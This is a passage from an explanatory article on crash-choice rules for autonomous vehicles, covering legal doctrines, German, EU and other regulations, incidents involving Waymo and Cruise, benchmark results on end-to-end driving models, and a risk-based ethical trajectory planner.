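Designers still have to decide what counts as a proper distance from other vehicles. Suppose the car in the 80 km/h example needs the opposite lane for two seconds, and another car is approaching at the same speed from 120 metres away. The gap between them closes by 89 metres, leaving 31. If the proper distance is 25 metres, the car may swerve and miss the pedestrian, but if it is 40 metres, the car must stay in its lane and will hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that requiring too much distance can rule out workable escapes,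 and note that the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is considerably longer than the law requires.

The principles are also unclear about objects. Some passages protect only other road users, while others forbid the vehicle from coming too close to a new object. The conclusion adds that the vehicle will not intentionally create one collision to resolve another. Taken literally, this rule would make the car hit a pedestrian rather than swerve into a rubbish bin, which is almost certainly not the intention.

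The principles also don't determine which of two people the vehicle should hit when both are already in its path, such as when one pedestrian steps out from the left and another from the right. The vehicle must still soften the collision.

### Does this punish small mistakes?

Suppose a child chases a ball into the path of an autonomous vehicle while another car is coming the other way. Under the duty-of-care view, the vehicle brakes rather than swerving into the other car, and it hits the child. The child may die for a small mistake, perhaps made without understanding the danger, though no court would impose that penalty for stepping into the road. The adults in the other car take on none of the risk.

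One reply is that the rule does not select people by fault. The vehicle treats whoever is in its path as the "imminent hazard", a term that D'Amato and colleagues also apply to animals, falling objects and hazards caused by the vehicle's own failure. If the vehicle's brakes failed in front of a pedestrian on a crossing, it would also be forbidden to swerve into someone else. The child is hit because the vehicle may not shift the danger to someone else, not as a punishment. But this exposes another weakness in the rule, since a completely blameless pedestrian gets no more protection than a reckless one.

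One could also reply that the vehicle still owes the child a duty of care. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for US state traffic laws, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, regardless of its other provisions. It also requires a speed that is reasonable given "actual and potential hazards", so a vehicle near a school should already have slowed down. These rules are a good reason for caution beforehand, but they do not help the vehicle choose an action once the child is a few metres away.

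The best reply is that the people in the oncoming car made no mistake. If they would face about as much danger as the child, shifting that danger to them is hard to justify.

This is much less convincing when the danger to them would be small. In the earlier choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting the back of a stationary car, the pedestrian's risk of severe injury was more than four times each car occupant's. If the pedestrian had just stepped out, the strict duty of care would require the vehicle to hit the pedestrian. A more moderate version could let the vehicle impose a small risk on an uninvolved person to prevent a much larger risk to someone else. Designers would then have to estimate and compare injuries, which the duty-of-care view was meant to avoid.

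### The doctrine of necessity

Drivers who break the law in an emergency can sometimes use the defence of necessity. They admit the offence but argue that it prevented something worse. Florida's standard jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues reproduce, set six conditions:

- The defendant reasonably believed that there was an emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
- The emergency threatened someone with significant harm.
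- The harm was real and imminent.
- The defendant had no other reasonable way to avoid it.
- The defendant committed the offence in order to avoid it.
- The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

Crossing an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian should easily meet the conditions for a necessity defense. In *People v. Morris* (1987), a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that citizens need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

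Sometimes a driver who leaves a lane needs no defence, because doing so was not an offence. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court said that drivers may leave a lane when it is prudent, for example to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. Under California's jury instructions, ordinary care includes swerving when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A car that did not swerve into an empty lane to avoid a collision could therefore be negligent in California, which is a practical objection to an absolute rule of obeying the traffic code.

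The necessity defence is weaker when a vehicle swerves into a space it cannot see, because nobody could reasonably determine beforehand how much harm the swerve would cause, so a court might treat it as negligent. A vehicle that caused the emergency might also lose the defence, but D'Amato and colleagues argue that it should still put people's safety before the traffic code.

The defence is also less strict than the duty-of-care view in one respect, because it might excuse some swerves that the duty-of-care view forbids. A jury has to weigh the harm avoided against the harm caused, whereas D'Amato and colleagues consider only whether there is a collision, regardless of its severity, and never allow the vehicle to breach its duty to a third party.

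A killing is much harder to defend on grounds of necessity. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a cabin boy to survive. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) examines the principles behind Anglo-American necessity cases as a starting point for programming vehicles.

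Legal judgements about people in emergencies are hard to apply to software. In 1951, the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. But excusing someone after a desperate decision does not show that a programmer should write the same decision into a rule.

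### Germany's guidelines and laws

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed, set out 20 rules. It reasoned that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, and that this kind of retrospective judgement cannot readily be programmed. It concluded that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, cannot be "clearly standardized". Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) points out that the rules are recommendations, not law.

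The Commission did prescribe one choice, requiring vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It recognised that the rule could backfire, for instance if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill, or if the damage cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because it is technically feasible and should work in most cases.

The Commission's rules on choosing between people are mainly prohibitions. Rule 9 strictly forbids any distinction based on "age, gender, physical or mental constitution". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries".

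These last two statements seem to conflict. The Commission explains that general programming happens before anyone knows who the victims will be. Programming that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in the interest even of those it later harms, much like a vaccine that in rare cases injures someone. Once the vehicle faces particular people, it must not sacrifice one to save several others.

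The condition that everyone benefits equally is very demanding. Suppose a program cuts motorists' yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6, and pedestrians' risk from 10 to 9. Everyone is safer, but motorists benefit more, so the program would fail the condition, taken literally. It would be more reasonable to require only that nobody's risk goes up.

The members also disagreed about cases in which everyone who might be hit is already in danger. For example, a car about to hit three people standing side by side might be able to steer slightly and hit only one of them, without endangering anyone new. The Commission found it reasonable to demand that the car take the course that kills the fewest people in such cases, but it could not reach full agreement and called for more research.

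Rule 9 ends by saying that "parties involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties". "Involved" could mean two things here. If it means whoever caused this particular danger, the pedestrian who stepped out is involved and the oncoming driver is not. If it means everyone who brings a motor vehicle onto the road, the oncoming driver is involved and the pedestrian may not be. In the opening scene, the first reading protects the people in the oncoming car and the second protects the pedestrians.

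In one of the Commission's own examples, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The Commission holds that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, so the car need not go over the cliff. But if the children count as uninvolved, the car must not sacrifice them either.

German lawmakers adopted only part of this. Since July 2021, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act has required every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid harm to human life, it must not provide for "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The Act neither forbids offsetting victims against one another nor requires the vehicle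 to save the larger number.

Most German legal scholars believe that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids sacrificing one person to save several. Elsewhere in Europe, lawmakers may have more freedom. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks, which could support a rule that reduces deaths.

A more detailed German ordinance followed in 2022, and the government last amended it in May 2026. According to the text on Gesetze im Internet, the federal government's law portal, the vehicle must avoid a collision if it can, either by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody, including its own occupants. The ordinance doesn't specify what the vehicle should do if every possible swerve endangers someone. But if the vehicle can save its passengers' lives only by endangering the lives of people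 outside, it must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its passengers.

The "Mercedes rule" stops manufacturers from ranking passengers above other people, but not from ranking them below. Lawyers call it that because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, contain the same two prohibitions as German law. When the system cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, it must not weight people by their personal characteristics. It must also not put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those of people outside. The regulation also requires the system to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to everyone, but it does not specify how to divide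 any risk that remains.

UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping regulation, does not rank the people an imminent crash could hurt. It was written for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so most of the dilemmas in this debate should not arise there. The original 2020 version also forbade the vehicle to cross a lane marking during an evasive manoeuvre. That is stricter than the duty-of-care view, which allows a vehicle to cross into an empty lane.

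ISO 39003, an international standard from 2023, gives guidance on the ethical questions that designers of autonomous vehicles should consider. It is voluntary, and it does not cover the technical method of making decisions or the desired outcomes, so a manufacturer could follow it while using almost any of the published choice rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A vehicle must also drive legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This leaves room for an occasional offence to avoid a crash. The Act itself sets an overall level of safety but contains no rule for choosing between victims. The comparison with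 careful drivers would not supply one, because such drivers have no agreed answer to a dilemma.

Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all'intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?* reports that the Italian government approved a draft reform of the Highway Code on October 13, 2026. The draft, which is not yet law, would define automated and fully automated vehicles for the first time. It would also introduce a "controllore", a person who must intervene in emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself. The newspaper notes that deciding who is responsible for a crash does not settle who should choose the vehicle's principles beforehand. A human supervisor is unlikely to make the choice during an emergency, because there may be only a second or so to act.

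### Which choice rules would these texts exclude?

These official texts prescribe only one choice, which is to damage property instead of people. The German and EU texts also forbid certain grounds for choosing between people, while the others leave that choice open.

| Text | Published rules it would exclude |
|---|---|
| Ethics Commission's guidelines | Valences based on age; the utilitarian rule when it sacrifices an uninvolved person |
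| German Road Traffic Act | Valences based on age; the egalitarian rule when it increases everyone's harm |
| German ordinance | Threshold egoism and the egoistic setting of the "ethical knob", when lives are at stake |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Valences based on age; threshold egoism and the egoistic setting |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (2020 text) | Any rule that selects a swerve across a lane marking |
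| ISO 39003 | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None expressly |
| Italian draft, as reported | None |

The German Act requires vehicles to reduce harm, so the egalitarian rule conflicts with it when the rule equalizes harm by making everyone worse off, as it did in de Moura and colleagues' simulation.

Risk-averse altruism can also break the rule about passengers. At 54 km/h, the altruistic vehicle hits the child to spare its passengers, which ranks them above the child if lives are at stake on both sides.

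The rules are less clear on whether a vehicle may use age to predict injuries. If it did so to minimise harm, it would tend to steer towards younger people. The Commission's ban on "any distinction" seems to rule this out. The Act forbids "weighting", but a manufacturer could argue that predicting an injury is not weighting a person's life. The legally safest course in Germany would be to use the same injury curve for every pedestrian.

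With that precaution, the utilitarian rule, the contractarian rule and Leben's algorithm could all comply with the German Act. In Leben's example with one passenger and four pedestrians, a manufacturer could therefore program the car either to hit the pedestrians or to swerve into the wall.

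## What do automated vehicles on the road do now?

Because the law leaves so much open, the choice is largely up to the companies that build the vehicles. Those companies have mostly described in public how their vehicles brake.

### What the companies have published

According to Tesla's owner's manuals, automatic emergency braking is meant to make frontal crashes less severe. The car brakes when it calculates that such a crash is unavoidable, but it can stop braking if the driver steers sharply or accelerates. This leaves any choice between crashes to the driver, and a robotaxi has no driver to make it.

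Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described a second system that runs alongside its main driving software, checks the planned path for obstacles, and can brake if the main software has missed one. Baidu, which operates robotaxis in China, publishes the code of its Apollo driving platform. When Apollo's planner finds no acceptable speed profile, the code defaults to stopping along the current path. Baidu's commercial robotaxis may use different code.

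Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot takes over the driving in motorway traffic. German regulators approved it in 2021 under UN Regulation No. 157, which requires it to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision describes hard braking but does not explain whether the software also considered steering, or how it would have weighed a danger to someone else.

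None of these descriptions ranks road users or gives a rule for choosing between them. The software may have no such rule, or the company may not have published it. A vehicle can also favour some people even if nobody wrote a ranking, as de Moura and colleagues' simulated car did when its performance terms steered it toward the pedestrians.

Remarks by individual engineers, such as David Twohig's in Caradisiac, are weaker evidence than a published design.

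### The Mercedes remark

The best-known statement of this kind came from Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. At the Paris Motor Show in October 2016, he told *Car and Driver* that if an automated car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". Newspapers reported that Mercedes would sacrifice pedestrians for its customers. Daimler, the parent company, replied that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives, and that it aimed to avoid dilemmas altogether.

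Von Hugo argued that a car should protect the people it is certain to save, because if it sacrifices its passengers for people outside, no one can be sure what will happen to those people next.

Passengers are easier to save because the car already protects them, which weakens this argument. In the earlier choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a stationary car, a car that protected whoever it was surest of saving would hit the pedestrian to spare its passengers a much smaller risk. Uncertainty is a good reason to weight the severity of each injury by its probability, but doing so often favours protecting the person outside the car.

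Neither the remark nor Daimler's reply shows how any Mercedes chose between crashes. The German and EU rules described earlier have since forbidden manufacturers to put passengers' lives first.

### Why braking in the lane is the usual answer

Braking reduces the speed of a frontal impact, whatever is ahead. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so even a modest reduction in speed helps a lot. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, braking cut the impact speed from 50 to 32 km/h and the car's energy by about 60%. Braking would have had the same effect if the software had mistaken the pedestrian for a rubbish bin, whereas a swerve based on that mistake could have been disastrous.

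Other people can also predict the path of a car that slows down in a straight line. A pedestrian who sees the car coming may jump aside, and if the car swerves the same way, it may hit them.

The third reason is tyre grip, which the car has to share between braking and steering. If $a_{\max}$ is the most the tyres can deliver in any direction, then roughly

$$a_{\text{brake}}^2+a_{\text{steer}}^2\le a_{\max}^2$$

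If a car's tires can provide at most 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, the car can accelerate sideways at 4.8 m/s² and still brake at 6.4 m/s². If it uses all its grip to steer, it cannot brake, so a failed swerve ends in a crash at nearly full speed.

Braking can cause a collision from behind, as it did in Denver. It also gives little protection against a car that crosses into the vehicle's lane, as in the Los Angeles crash that The Machine Record describes.

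### When steering does better

To stop, a car needs a distance of $v^2/2a$. To move sideways by a width $w$ using all its grip, it needs a time of $\sqrt{2w/a}$, during which it travels

$$d_{\text{steer}}=v\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a}}$$

Doubling the speed therefore doubles the distance for steering but quadruples the distance for braking. These are the distances for a sideways move of 2 metres and a limit of 8 m/s², leaving out the initial delay, which affects both:

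| Speed (km/h) | Braking to a stop (m) | Steering clear (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| 70 | 23.6 | 13.7 |

The two distances are equal at about 41 km/h. The true speed is higher because a car cannot build up its full sideways force instantly and its rear must also clear the obstacle. The speed would be lower for a narrower obstacle.

Simulations by Arab and colleagues show the same pattern. In their T-junction scene, a car travelling at between 30 and 72 km/h approaches a truck that is blocking the road. On dry road, braking alone avoided 45% of the crashes, compared with 81% for manoeuvres that included steering. Braking alone avoided none above about 56 km/h, while manoeuvres that included steering still avoided a crash in about 35% of cases at 72 km/h.

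Steering always avoided the truck when impact was more than 1.3 seconds away, but at 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy succeeded in more than 27% of cases. When impact was one second away and the road had less than about a third of its dry grip, no strategy avoided the truck at any speed.

Swerving also requires enough room. In eight tests that varied the gap beside the truck, swerving never helped when the gap was narrow, while braking reduced the severity in half of those cases. Eight tests are too few to give a reliable rate. The study also assumes that the car's sensors detect every obstacle, and it lists oncoming traffic, loss of control and being hit from behind as hazards of swerving.

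The crash was unavoidable but could still be made less severe in only 1.9% of the main simulations. Arab and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the junction, where the car could usually either avoid the truck or do very little. Their category of crashes that cannot be made less severe seems too broad, though, because half a second of hard braking on a dry road cuts the car's speed by about 14 km/h.

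A car deciding whether to swerve must also consider what happens if the swerve fails. In the example with the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, a car that brakes is certain to hit the pedestrian, with a 16% risk of severe injury. If it swerves without braking and fails, it hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, and the risk is 41%. If there is nobody else to hit, swerving is better only if it fails less than $16/41$, or about 39%, of the time. The car has room to miss only a pedestrian at the edge of its path, so swerving is probably the wrong choice for one in the middle.

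Cars must also calculate the swerve in time. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested a small electric car that had to steer around a suddenly detected static obstacle at roughly 5 to 7 m/s (18 to 25 km/h). In the hardest test, with 1.4 seconds to impact, the optimising planner failed to find a path around the obstacle, but a simple backup, modelled on a driver who turns the wheel as fast as possible, steered the car past it.

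In the hardest tests the car also sped up, because steering alone would not have moved it far enough sideways in time. This is risky if the obstacle might be a person, because the car hits them harder if the swerve fails. Speeding up was probably also unnecessary, since an obstacle 1.4 seconds away at 7 m/s is 9.8 metres ahead, and a car with the delay and braking assumed throughout stops in about 4.5 metres. But Gharavi and colleagues were comparing ways of planning a swerve, and their planner penalised any loss of speed.

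### The attentive-driver benchmark

Waymo judges its vehicles' emergency responses against NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a model of a sober human driver who is already looking at the danger. The model estimates when that driver would realise something was wrong and start to brake or steer. Engineers then replay the same conflict with the model in place of the software and compare the results.

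Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is always alert and sober. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

The benchmark measures how soon and how well a driver responds, so it is of little use for judging how a vehicle chooses between victims. Two vehicles could both match the attentive driver and still hit different people. Comparing their total injury risk would show some of these differences, but it would mean adopting the utilitarian rule as the standard.

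### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a collision on January 23, 2026, between an empty Waymo car and a nine-year-old girl. The account is based partly on video from the school and the car. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. She crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it, and the front right of the Waymo car hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

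The NTSB confirms that the Waymo was initially traveling at 17 mph (27 km/h) but gives no impact speed. Waymo says its car hit the child at under 6 mph (10 km/h) and that an attentive human driver would have done so at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver. For an average adult hit by an ordinary car, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a risk of severe injury of about 4% at the lower speed and 9% at the higher, though it may not be accurate for a nine-year-old.

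A small difference in when braking starts accounts for the gap between 6 and 14 mph. With braking at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The simulated human therefore started to brake 2 metres later, a delay of about 0.26 seconds at 17 mph. Another 0.15 seconds of delay would have meant no braking before impact. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed in its post but does not name it or give the response time it assumed, so readers cannot check how much the result depends on that time.

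A bigger limitation is that the comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, so it tests their reactions in the last second but not the speed of their approach. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph stretch. By the earlier calculation, a Waymo that had stayed at 15 mph would have stopped in time, while the simulated human, starting from 15 mph, would have hit the girl at about 10 mph. A careful parent who knew the school might well have driven at 15 mph or less past a queue of cars at drop-off time.

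On January 28, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo robotaxi that struck a child near a school. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the day, including whether they keep to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The notice contains no findings, and in March the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. Waymo has also reviewed the collision with California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

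### After the first impact

A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows why a vehicle also needs criteria for what to do after it hits someone. A human driver struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The man in the Dallas crash that CBS News reported in 2026 ended up in front of a Waymo in much the same way.

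The Cruise car braked but hit the woman. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so after stopping, the car tried to pull over. She was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h), causing severe injuries.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay where they were after a similar crash. Engineers hired by the company's lawyers concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

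The first collision was probably close to forced, but the second resulted from the decision to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor crash, because a stopped car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it is dangerous if there is any real chance that someone is under the car. Suppose that chance is 1%, and that moving would almost certainly severely injure anyone there. Pulling over then carries about a 1% risk of severe injury. Staying put might have a 2% chance of causing another crash, with a 10% chance of severe injury if it does, for a total risk of 0.2%. The car should therefore stay where it is, even though it is 99% likely that nobody is underneath.

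The choice rules in the earlier sections would not have prevented this on their own. They compare predicted collisions, and the Cruise software predicted none because it had lost track of the woman. In such a case, a vehicle needs a rule for missing information, such as staying still after hitting a pedestrian until it has located them.

The Santa Monica car followed a safer sequence. It stopped in its lane, and the girl walked to the kerb. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road. A remote person has time to decide how a car should move after a collision, but not to make the decision before impact.

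### When one learned network does the driving

The rules in the earlier sections are written for software that lists possible actions and compares their outcomes. An end-to-end model has no obvious step where it could do this, or where it could detect a dilemma and switch criteria. Tesla has described its Full Self-Driving software as end-to-end since version 12, which reached customers in 2024.

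When a model learns to drive from recordings of human driving, its training determines what it does before a crash, but most of those recordings are uneventful. They contain few emergency stops and presumably almost no cases in which a driver had to choose between two people. The model will still do something in such a case, possibly something nobody intended.

*ReactBench-AD*, a benchmark from the University of Limerick and the car-parts company Valeo, tests only whether these models react to a hazard at all. The researchers took 4,273 real driving scenes with the vehicle travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into each scene, at the point the vehicle would reach in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Each model then planned a path for the original scene and for the edited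 one, so any difference between the two paths came from the object.

The researchers tested six models with published weights. Four build on models trained on images and text, and two on models that generate video. These are the shares of safe plans in the larger of the two datasets when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead. The middle column applies the plan made without the pedestrian to the scene that contains one:

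| Model | Pedestrian hidden from model | Pedestrian visible |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 5.1% | 22.7% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 11.2% | 23.5% |
| AutoVLA | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| ReCogDrive | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| DriveWAM | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| SimWAM | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Two seconds is plenty of time. Even at 40 km/h, a car needs to brake at only 2.8 m/s² to stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds. Nvidia's two Alpamayo models had to work with unfamiliar camera inputs in this dataset. On the other dataset, which resembles their training data, Alpamayo 1.5 did better, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

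Unavoidable collisions explain very little of this poor performance. They made up only 22% and 28% of the samples at half a second and none at longer times, and leaving them out changed the models' improvement by at most 0.2 percentage points. Most collisions at half a second were therefore avoidable by the benchmark's definition, yet no model avoided more than 1% of them.

That definition is generous, because it assumes that the car brakes instantly. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within the distance it would cover in half a second at its initial speed only if that speed is below about 29 km/h. A delay of 0.2 seconds lowers the limit to about 17 km/h. Roughly 45% of the scenes in the larger dataset begin at 20 km/h or more, so at least that share would be unavoidable with a realistic delay. With one second or more before impact, full braking is enough at every speed in the test, even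 with the delay.

The inserted objects were not perfectly realistic, but this probably does not explain the models' failures. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the objects, and three of the models also failed in a control test with real stationary vehicles, where none of their plans was safe at one second or less.

### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

The two Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan a path. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the explanation usually included the pedestrian and an instruction to slow down or stop, but in most cases the car would not have slowed enough on the planned path to avoid a collision. Even when the researchers replaced the explanation with an instruction to stop immediately, most sampled paths from each model still led to a collision.

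Such a model, if given a crash rule as written instructions, might output the rule correctly and still steer the car into the person the rule was meant to protect. An investigator who relied on the model's written explanation could also misunderstand why the car acted as it did.

More training for ordinary driving seemed to make the problem worse. Over three stages of training, ReCogDrive's score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8. But in scenes below 20 km/h with a stationary car two seconds ahead, its improvement from seeing the car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

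The researchers then tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, looked unpromising. In a trial with 32 attempts per scene, all the attempts at a scene usually earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from in that scene. It would have learned a safe plan from only 1.3% of the scenes. The flat collision penalty in de Moura and colleagues' original algorithm caused a similar problem.

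Training the model on examples of what to do worked much better. The researchers built target paths that kept the car on its original course and stopped it a metre short of the object, with braking capped at 8 m/s². A short round of training on these paths, mixed with ordinary scenes and scenes with harmless objects beside the road, raised the improvement in safe plans from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. In the test with real stationary vehicles, safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The model's score for ordinary driving fell only slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0.

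The test covers single plans by research models, so it does not show how a Tesla or a Waymo would respond. A car on the road makes a new plan several times a second and might brake a moment later.

The training method shows that a crash rule for an end-to-end model can be in the training data instead of the code. The researchers kept the scenes in which a collision was unavoidable and set full braking as the target. This target was in effect a rule to brake as hard as possible and stay on course. An investigator could find the rule in the training data if the company kept those records.

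The same editing method could reveal preferences that nobody wrote down. Testers could place one pedestrian to the left of the car's path and another to the right, then swap them and check whether the planned path changed. If a model steered towards adults more often than children, or towards people with one skin colour more often than another, testers would see it in the paired scenes before a real crash happened.

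## Is a separate decision mode needed at all?

De Moura and colleagues' software had to switch criteria when a crash was unavoidable, because it gave every crash the same penalty and so could not rank them. Designers could instead penalize each possible crash according to how likely it is and how badly it would hurt people, and use those penalties in all driving. The vehicle would then choose between two crashes the same way it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist.

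### A planner that always measures risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich describe a planner of this kind in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. The planner generates many possible paths from the vehicle's current state and calculates the risk each path poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any. The vehicle follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then the planner repeats the process.

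The risk to road user $i$ is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause:

$$R_i=p_i\,H_i,\qquad H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{area}}}$$

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm $H$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the probability of a severe injury (MAIS3+) in US crash records. It depends on the road user's own velocity change $\Delta v$ and on which part of the vehicle is hit. The researchers fitted one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, sex and property damage.

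The risk along a path changes from moment to moment, and the planner uses the highest value as the risk of the whole path. This shortcut, described earlier, can understate the total risk.

### The five principles

The first principle, maximum acceptable risk, rules out paths that exceed a risk limit unless the planner has no valid path left. In the article's example, a car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society to set the limit by deciding how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility.

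The other four principles make up the risk cost of a path:

$$J_{risk}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

The published equation prints $J_B$ again in the last term, but the text makes clear that it should be $J_R$. For $n$ road users, the terms are

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

$$J_M=\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma},\qquad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, so it favours the path with the lowest total risk. $J_E$ is the average gap between two people's risks and stands for equal treatment. $J_M$ gives priority to the worst-off by counting the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Because it ignores probability, it could outweigh the other terms, so the exponent $\gamma$ reduces it. A possible harm of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the cost function when $\gamma$ is 1, but only about 0.01 when $\gamma$ is 5.

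$J_R$ accounts for responsibility by reducing the weight of a person's risk by a share $r_i$ if that person helped to create the danger. Road users can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, brought a heavy vehicle onto the road, or had more room to avoid the crash, like a driver who runs into the car in front. One purpose is to discourage people who know that automated vehicles will stop from stepping out in front of them.

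Geisslinger and colleagues keep $r_i$ below 1 so that the planner never ignores anyone's risk completely. As printed, however, $J_B$ divides each person's risk by $n$ and $J_R$ does not, so together they give that risk a weight of $w_B(1/n-r_i)$. With four road users and an $r_i$ of 0.5, the weight is negative, and these terms favor plans that put the responsible person in more danger. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well would correct this, and the article's description suggests that the researchers meant to do this.

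The total cost of a path is

$$J_{total}=\begin{cases}J_{risk}+J_{comfort}+J_{mobility}&\text{if a valid path exists}\\J_{risk}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So even this planner has a mild mode switch. When every path involves a collision or too much risk, it ignores comfort and progress but still compares risks in the same way.

### What the simulations found

The researchers ran their planner through 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were hand-made to be dangerous. The planner gave all its principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

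Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that measured risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The vehicle's own risk was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner created much less risk for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The crashes that actually happened in the simulations are weaker evidence, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm in them with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk estimates and to the small number of crashes. The simulated traffic followed fixed paths and never reacted to the vehicle, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

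Equal weights have a drawback that the article does not discuss. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 1% and 5%, another gives them 5% each, and the worst possible harm is the same on both. Leaving out responsibility and the identical $J_M$ term, the costs are

$$0.03+0.04=0.07\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.05+0=0.05$$

The planner takes the second path, which is worse for one person and better for nobody. The levelling-down problem therefore also arises in ordinary driving. Raising the safest person's risk by a small amount $\varepsilon$ increases $J_B$ by $\varepsilon/n$ and lowers $J_E$ by $2\varepsilon/n$, so designers can prevent levelling down by keeping $w_E$ below half of $w_B$.

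### Whose view of the risk?

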